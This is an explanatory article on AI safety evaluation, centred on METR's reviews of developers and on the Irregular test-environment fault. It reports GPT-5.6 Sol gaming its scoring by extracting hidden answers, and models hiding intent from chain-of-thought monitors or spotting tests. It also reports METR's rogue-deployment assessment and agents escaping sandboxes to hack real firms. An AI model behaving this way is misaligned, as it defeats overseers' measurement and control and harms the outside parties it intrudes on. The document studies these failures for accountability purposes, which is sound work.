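# Reliance on a single outside evaluator for AI safety approval

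## What it means to rely on one evaluator's verdict

Relying on a single outside evaluator means treating one outside body's verdict as enough to settle whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe to release or use. The practice is recent and grew out of voluntary arrangements, such as a pilot on OpenAI's GPT-4, in which companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) let small research groups test their models. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), companies increasingly rely on external results to judge whether a model is safe to deploy, yet the evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time.

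The developer is the company that builds the system. The evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests or reviews the system or the developer's safety practices. The regulator is a public authority with legal power over the developer. A government body can be an evaluator without being a regulator. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the government but cannot block a release. Customers, insurers and the public take no part in the evaluation and usually see only its conclusion.

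### Tests, audits, certificates and sign-offs

People use the words for outside review loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) calls "evaluation" and "audit" contested terms that different communities define differently.

*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the blood test as an example of testing: a laboratory determines one or more characteristics of a sample. An AI test might give a model access to a practice computer system and record whether it finds a hidden file. The score alone doesn't show whether the model is safe, because someone still has to decide what score would be alarming.

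An audit compares a developer's systems or conduct with stated claims or standards. The auditor needs enough access to verify the claims and must report the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information". It concludes that frontier AI auditing by that standard did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a few recent reviews had reached the lowest of its proposed assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a review supports.

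A certificate is written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. Someone must first write those requirements down, and few agreed ones exist for frontier AI. Even where such requirements exist, the assurance does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, according to a note in the standard definition reproduced in *Attestation*, a glossary page from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X.

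A sign-off here means an evaluator's statement that others treat as clearing a system or practice, whether or not the evaluator meant it that way. If a launch announcement cites a test score as the reason customers can feel safe, the score has become a sign-off, even if the tester did not agree to that use. Financial auditing has long had a similar problem. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a more modest mandate. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term for this, the "expectations gap", and warn that AI auditing could inherit it.

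### Authority in law and authority in practice

Some verdicts matter because a statute gives them a role. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Under California's SB 813, an organisation can earn an official designation as an independent verifier, but developers do not have to hire one. A designated body's verdict would be decisive in California only if buyers, insurers and courts treated it that way.

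An evaluator can also gain authority without a statute, and the British institute is the clearest case. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It described its work as a secondary check and said that it was not a regulator. In a later post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff at the renamed AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification. By 2026 the institute still had no power to impose decisions, yet Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reported that governments, industry and researchers depend on its evaluations of more than 30 frontier models.

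One response is to give such a body the powers its audience already assumes it has. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued for this in 2024 on the grounds that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance. A statute can impose the wrong duties, but it at least specifies what the evaluator must examine and to whom it reports. When an evaluator gains authority by habit, nothing written sets these duties. The evaluator can repeat its disclaimer in every report, but procurement officers are not obliged to read it.

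### How dependence arises

Reliance on a single evaluator is largely due to a shortage of qualified ones. According to *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, testing whether a model would help a novice engineer a dangerous pathogen may require biologists to write the questions, people skilled at drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and classified data on existing biological agents. Few organisations can assemble all of these. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few third parties can do rigorous and secure assessments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says the capacity lies with "a handful of well-resourced organisations". Politics may further reduce the number of acceptable evaluators. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported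 attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

Even expert evaluators can do little without access, which developers control. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. These authors work for evaluation organisations and have an interest in better terms, but their observation is hard to dispute. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access that any paying user has. Those who probe a model uninvited risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists this risk among the barriers to outside scrutiny. In the auditee-pays model, the party under review chooses and pays its reviewer. This makes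 opinion shopping possible, which means choosing or replacing evaluators to get a favourable verdict.

Once an evaluator has access to a company's confidential material, secrecy makes its work difficult for others to repeat. Some of this secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who report evidence and reasoned conclusions, but outsiders must take more of the conclusion on trust. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask the evaluator Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such redactions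 can remove the evidence needed for a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of an evaluator's work to test whether the report was accurate. The Frontier Model Forum also describes practical obstacles to replication, which takes time and computing power, may depend on company secrets, and has to cope with models that give different answers to the same question.

A regulator without its own testers has to rely on someone else's report. Regulators could in principle test models themselves, but most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary staff, and frontier systems change faster than public bodies usually hire. Even Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had about two dozen researchers in early 2024, said it could not evaluate every released model.

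Whoever relies on an evaluator's verdict often reads only one sentence of it. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion from a limited review: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An opening clause limits that finding to three weeks of work through the developer's standard interface. Without the clause, readers soon take "no evidence" to mean that the system cannot do this. A review of this kind would miss abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out, as well as any system the developer had not disclosed. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to specify the version tested, the permitted uses and the elements left out, and they want a new review for each new version. Readers may not find such limits, because the system cards that developers publish alongside new models often omit an evaluator's methods and sometimes its name.

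### What a pass is worth

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much confidence a favourable verdict can add and how easily that gain disappears.

Suppose that one system in ten has a serious flaw, and that the evaluator detects 60% of serious flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 have a serious flaw, and the evaluator catches 60 of them and passes 40. It also passes 855 of the 900 sound systems. A system that passes therefore has a 40 in 895 chance of a serious flaw, or about 4.5%, which is less than half the original 10%. In general, if p is the chance of a serious flaw before the review, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a serious flaw after a pass is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

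Now suppose the evaluator works as well as before, but the developer relaxes its own checks because it expects the review. Two in ten systems then arrive with a serious flaw.

| Per 1,000 systems | Developer keeps its own checks | Developer relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a serious flaw | 100 | 200 |
| Flawed systems the evaluator catches | 60 | 120 |
| Flawed systems that pass | 40 | 80 |
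| Sound systems that pass | 855 | 760 |
| Chance of a serious flaw after a pass | about 4.5% | about 9.5% |

A system that passes is now almost as likely to be flawed as one from a careful developer with no outside review. The evaluator's record looks better, though, because it has caught twice as many flaws. If the share of flawed systems rises to about 21%, the benefit of outside review disappears.

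Whether developers do relax in this way is an empirical question, and independent review could instead make them more careful. Brundage and colleagues expect that a developer facing such review may invest in safeguards earlier. If that halved the share of flawed systems to 5%, a system that passed would have about a 2.2% chance of being flawed. Either way, the verdict's value depends on the developer's behaviour as well as the evaluator's skill, and someone who reads only the verdict learns nothing about that behaviour.

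Readers can also misjudge the evaluator's skill. Someone who assumed that the evaluator catches 95% of serious flaws would conclude from the careful developer's pass that the chance that a serious flaw remains is 0.6%, when it is actually 4.5%. Detection rates vary with time and effort. The AI Security Institute distinguishes quick automated testing, which takes a week or two and which it rates as low in accuracy, from deep work with human experts, which can take several weeks. It also admits that it has a long way to go before it can claim to draw out the most that a determined user could get from a model.

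If a second evaluator has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently of it, a careful developer's system that passes both reviews has about a 1.9% chance of a serious flaw. If both evaluators use the same tests and miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 4.5%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once because they share a supplier, a method or an assumption. In practice, using two such evaluators comes close to single-point reliance, in which a safety decision depends on one evaluator's verdict and no second check could catch its error.

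### The case for a single evaluator

Although an independent second check helps a lot, there are good reasons why a developer or a government might prefer a single evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum comes close to demanding several every time in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to staff, systems and records. The Forum asks developers to take in multiple organisations and to let them disclose where their conclusions differ.

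Security is the most concrete reason to limit the number of evaluators. Each additional organisation with deep access could leak model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or details of dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* considers leaks unlikely but recognises the risk, and adds that serving outside evaluators can strain a developer's staff.

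A single evaluator can also develop deeper expertise, because a team that examines many models from several developers learns where to look for flaws. According to CEPA, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Dividing the same few specialists among ten organisations might leave none of those organisations able to find such flaws.

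Repeating reviews can also be wasteful. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that even a limited review could cost $300,000 to $600,000. International trade has long addressed repeated testing through common standards and mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results. ISO credits its standards with reducing the need for duplicate tests. Granados Hernández fears that AI will instead face a patchwork of overlapping national regimes.

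A single evaluator can be easier to hold to account. If five organisations each examine a part, they may leave a gap between the parts that none of them is responsible for. For more demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the result.

These are strong arguments for putting one body in charge of a review, but much weaker ones for leaving that body unchecked. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests under the same security rules, see only part of the sensitive material, and cost far less than a full duplicate review. The lead evaluator would keep its expertise and responsibility, and would know that someone might find its mistakes.

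### Who answers for an error

The accountability argument also assumes that the one evaluator answers for its verdict. Suppose that a system passes review and then causes serious harm. The developer can point to the independent pass. Brundage and colleagues list this among the attractions of auditing for companies, since favourable evidence may help a firm show in court that it followed best practice. The evaluator can cite the limits of its review and blame the developer, because a limited review takes the company's statements largely at face value. It may also have disclaimed responsibility in advance. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute gave its feedback without warranties as to accuracy and said that it was not responsible for release decisions. The regulator, if there is one, can say that it had no power to act or that it relied on the recognised expert.

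The problem is hard to fix because each party's defense may be true: the developer obtained a review, the evaluator stated the review's limits, and the regulator lacked the staff to do better. The harm falls on people who took no part in the arrangement and may never have seen the caveats.

Three questions apply to every case, in AI or outside it: what the evaluator checked, who treated its verdict as decisive, and who took responsibility for the error when the verdict was wrong. An evaluator may check carefully within stated limits, but a customer or minister may still treat its report as clearance. Another evaluator may claim broad authority on little evidence. Sometimes nobody takes responsibility for an error, because each party's account of its own role is accurate.

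## METR: how research pilots came to be read as audits

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm by acting on their own. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of models and of developers' safety work between March 2023 and September 2026, 19 of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, which anyone can download and test without asking the company.

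### The GPT-4 pilot

The earliest entry on the list covers GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, became METR later that year. The team examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective in preliminary experiments.

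A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators running this kind of test first have to turn it into an agent, a program that can take actions. ARC Evals connected GPT-4 and Claude to software tools and let them reason in writing between steps. The team's first public report on the method describes four such agents and twelve tasks. The easiest was to find information in a file system, and one of the hardest was to carry out a complete phishing attack, tricking someone into giving up a password.

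ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on a particular task), and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary instructions miss. The team also lacked access to the final model, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the earlier versions. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited those versions, so the result did not firmly establish the limits of what the released model could do. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

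The terms of the work, like the access, were limited. A confidentiality agreement covered the tests, and ARC Evals had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the company what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. If the team had found something alarming, OpenAI could have released the model anyway, and the public might not have learned of the disagreement.

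### What METR said it had not done

Some people came to think of METR as an auditor. In 2024, METR published a clarification saying that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said that neither amounted to meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which it could do without being an auditor.

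An Anthropic employee later cited this disclaimer in an online discussion of whether the company should submit to outside audits. He knew of no third party that could currently perform one, and he called the idea a "fabricated option". METR replied that this conclusion would be misleading. It admitted that it was short of staff and could not promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but it considered the companies' reluctance to share access and information a bigger obstacle.

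In the same exchange, METR said it had issued the disclaimer because it did not want to "accidentally safety-wash". It also hoped to dispel the belief that it had official oversight relationships with all the laboratories and would tell the public if anything really concerning was happening. People who believe this will take METR's silence as good news. But when an evaluator is bound by a confidentiality agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether it is silent because it found nothing or because it is not allowed to speak.

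It is hard to establish how many people held this belief or whether any of them acted on it. METR reported "some confusion" but gave no figures, and no regulator is known to have cleared a model because METR had tested it. The misreading seems to have been a vague public impression, which is harder to correct than a false claim in a document because nobody is responsible for it.

### Checking a developer's argument

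In August 2025 METR began a different kind of work, reviewing a developer's written case that its models were safe. Anthropic had drafted a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

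METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes much better access than ARC Evals had two years earlier. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on.

One of these assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. Monitors can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the text while behaving as before. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and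 revised parts of the report.

METR could test Anthropic's reasoning quite hard, but it was less able to check facts that Anthropic did not go back and investigate. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had done only one interview when it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. METR said publicly that it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

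METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review had raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version had 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue unintended goals almost by instinct, without writing anything that revealed them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's work as "an independent review". The description is fair to METR's judgment, since Anthropic checked the text for confidential material before publication and changed nothing. But a reader could easily take "independent" to mean that METR had verified the evidence too.

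METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), appeared in March 2026 and covered the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations. It was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four central claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. Models can often recognise that a test scenario is artificial, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied closely enough how this affected their behaviour.

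METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them.

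Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its review, so the review could not have served as clearance for release. METR used those weeks as evidence, saying it would have been less confident in its conclusion if major incidents had occurred in that time. This is a sensible way to update an estimate, but it means that part of the reassurance came from observing the model after its release.

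Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review but did not, and its confidentiality check led METR to reword only one minor point. METR was also allowed to say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommended the earlier one. Publishing both is useful because the final version alone would have made Anthropic's original case look stronger than it was. In the 2025 review, readers learned about the dropped issues only from a footnote that counted them.

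Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim, though this does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. An evaluator that existed only to endorse its partners would be very unlikely to publish such a conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, and by 5 November 2026 METR's *Updates* listed reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

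### The Frontier Risk Report

In all of these reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR responded to it. METR set the questions itself in its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, which covered February and March of that year. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought, and see non-public information about how staff used AI agents internally.

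In the report, METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page on the link aggregator Backlist, reproduces METR's summary, which groups the findings under means, motive and opportunity. To study means, METR used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. For motive, it examined incidents in which agents had deceived users or exceeded their instructions, including some the companies had reported to it privately. For opportunity, it looked at how well the companies monitored their agents.

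According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It called the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. METR made that claim in an update to its supporters, so it deserves some skepticism, but the exercise was certainly a large advance on METR's testing of an unfinished GPT-4.

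The companies took part voluntarily and kept some control over what the public saw. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions. METR could therefore base its judgment on everything it had seen, but readers could check that judgment only against the evidence the companies had agreed to release.

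A company could also leave the exercise without METR announcing it. This may have made it easier to persuade companies to join, but it weakens the result in a way that Anthropic's veto in March did not. METR could say that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared, but nobody outside would notice a silent withdrawal. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left after reading its private report, the public would still have seen a list of four participants, and the industry would have looked better than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it.

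METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had shaped the process. It would need their cooperation again, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that ran from August to October 2026. Even if no company makes a threat or a request, an evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to accept the access it is offered and to choose its disputes carefully.

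METR wrote that broad analysis and deep access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. But the finding that monitors could probably catch misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had wrongly answered a closely related question in 2025, apparently in good faith, and discovered the mistake only because METR asked again.

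### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows that even an evaluator's own measurements may not yield a clear verdict. OpenAI had given METR early access to the model, its new flagship. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

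To estimate it, METR gives a model many software tasks of known human length and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The method requires someone to decide what counts as a success, which was difficult with GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score its work. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored these attempts.

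| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest. Much of the spread comes from the long tasks, because they determine where the model's success curve falls below one half. If cheating counts as success, the model seems to fail so rarely that the estimate is far above the range where METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

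None of the three treatments is obviously correct. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do. The model might have been able to do the task honestly, and finding an exploit takes skill that matters for safety. METR did not regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement. To its credit, it published all three, although its standard method would have produced a single unremarkable figure. Transformer stated the problem in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and eWeek also explained the scoring choice, so in this case the press kept the caveat.

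METR still reached a conclusion about risk, although its own measurement had failed. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended in part on results from the company under evaluation.

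OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, classified the model as below "High" in AI self-improvement. High is a lower threshold than Critical, so this was a stronger claim than METR's stated conclusion, which left open whether the model had reached High. A reader who remembered only that METR had found no serious risk of self-improvement might think that METR and OpenAI agreed.

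Because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it, METR also thought that OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies. But METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It added that a pre-release test could not settle the matter, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

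The post opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. METR had attached the same note to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. An employee, Sato, said much the same about the earlier GPT-5 report, from which METR had removed details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

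### Whether evaluations lend companies cover

Some critics think that disclaimers of this kind do not undo the damage. One, an adviser to a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues that evaluators such as METR help the companies they examine. He argues that evaluations matter only if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous systems, and he knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to delay or restrict a model. He also thinks that companies should have to show that their research will not cause a catastrophe, and that evaluations shift this burden of proof by letting companies continue until someone else shows that it might. He adds that the companies' control over access keeps evaluators quiet, since insiders had told him that they would lose access if they criticised the companies publicly.

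METR's arrangements partly support the last point. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not fit the auditee-pays model. But companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which no donor can replace. METR's founder also previously worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Neither fact shows that METR has softened a finding. People who understand these systems well enough to test them have often worked for the companies that build them, just as financial regulators have often worked for banks.

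Evaluations have led to some changes, so the claim that they change nothing is too strong. Anthropic corrected its account of its own training because METR asked about it, and it rewrote parts of the Opus 4.6 report after METR's criticism. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the UK institute found in GPT-5. But the companies chose to make these changes, and the critic's complaint was that nobody could have forced them to. He is right about that in METR's case, because no finding in any of its reports obliged a developer to do anything.

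METR defends partial scrutiny as worth having in the meantime. Companies will share technical details more readily if they can check a report for secrets before it is published, and both sides can work out how an outside evaluation should run without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship. The results largely support this. Without METR, the public would probably not know that an outside group considered one of Anthropic's central safety arguments inadequately supported, or that agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. METR's methods also improved between 2023 and 2026, from testing unfinished versions of one model to reading internal documents and comparing four companies.

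This defence does not answer the argument about burden of proof. If lawmakers see a respected group examining every major model, they may feel less need to require anything, and better voluntary evaluations could reduce that need further in their eyes. Defenders of evaluation reply that several places already have laws on frontier AI, and that legislators find it easier to require testing once competent testers are available. Both effects are plausible, and little evidence shows which is larger.

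The criticism that METR gives companies cover is most convincing when a company benefits from METR's name and the public cannot see the terms. METR has addressed much of this by publishing the terms, including those that make it look weaker, and by preserving its first drafts. The rule that lets companies withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report is harder to defend, because disclosing the rule does not reveal whether any company used it. METR could fix this by naming every participating company before testing begins.

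METR still needs a developer's permission to do this work, even when the terms are published. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated their behaviour. Experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent.

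## Irregular: one testing contractor behind incidents at four developers

Some of the outside evaluators that developers rely on to judge their models also build the simulated networks in which they test a model's hacking skills. In 2026 a fault at one such company, Irregular, affected Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Models instructed to attack fictional companies reached the internet and broke into real ones.

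### What Irregular supplied

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. ComplexDiscovery reports that it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its services include assessing the risks that models pose. After testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for example, Irregular concluded that they "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool".

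Irregular also supplies the test environment. Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one in which the model helps a malicious employee get into a medium-sized company's main database. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to do this.

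Developers often remove a model's safeguards for these tests to learn what the model could do without them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model. Irregular's environments had an open internet connection, although Anthropic and OpenAI both believed they were cut off and the models were told the same.

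The companies' explanations leave some doubt about how this happened. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, but also a misunderstanding with Irregular, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of what the setup was. Irregular wrote that it had made internet access available unintentionally, and promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its clients. It also argued that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. An open connection would therefore not have looked wrong in every test Irregular ran.

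### How the fault came to light

Anthropic, a client of Irregular, discovered the fault before Irregular did. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw in that separate incident, but the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026).

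| Developer | How it learned of the fault | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July (a fourth incident in September) |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | First week of August |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September |

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google told the Guardian that it had seen no need for a public statement because the models had done no damage, according to Antena 3's Romanian news report *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. This is a poor reason for silence, because disclosing even a harmless break-in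 would have shown outsiders that the fault extended to a fourth developer.

The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. Google took at least 110 days. Anthropic's first disclosure came at least 90 days after an incident in April, but within a week of the company finding the problem. Most of Anthropic's delay was therefore due to slow detection, whereas Google knew about its incidents for about seven weeks before it confirmed them.

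### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In four of the six runs, Claude attacked the same company, which happened to share its name with a fictional target. The models generally treated real systems as part of the exercise and got in by basic means, such as weak passwords. By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

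This count was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents but had not yet examined anything. Anthropic thus caught the mistake partly because it had agreed to an outside investigation. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had dated its earliest incidents to April, so the new finding meant that tests from the same contractor had been reaching the internet for at least six months before anyone noticed.

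Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is fairly reassuring, because the method found the cases Anthropic already knew about. But Anthropic was using Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. When it tested a separate set of automated monitors on the incidents, one model's written reasoning led them to treat a real environment as simulated. A reviewer that reasons like the tested model might accept the same faulty reasoning.

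### One fault, several incidents

Irregular said much less than Anthropic about the extent of the problem. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that he had asked the company whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. Irregular had told Google about its incidents more than a week earlier. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but its refusal meant that outsiders could not learn from it how many developers had used the faulty environment.

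Irregular published its own account later in August. It wrote that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". It attributed the clash between a fictional company's name and a real web domain to a human oversight. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

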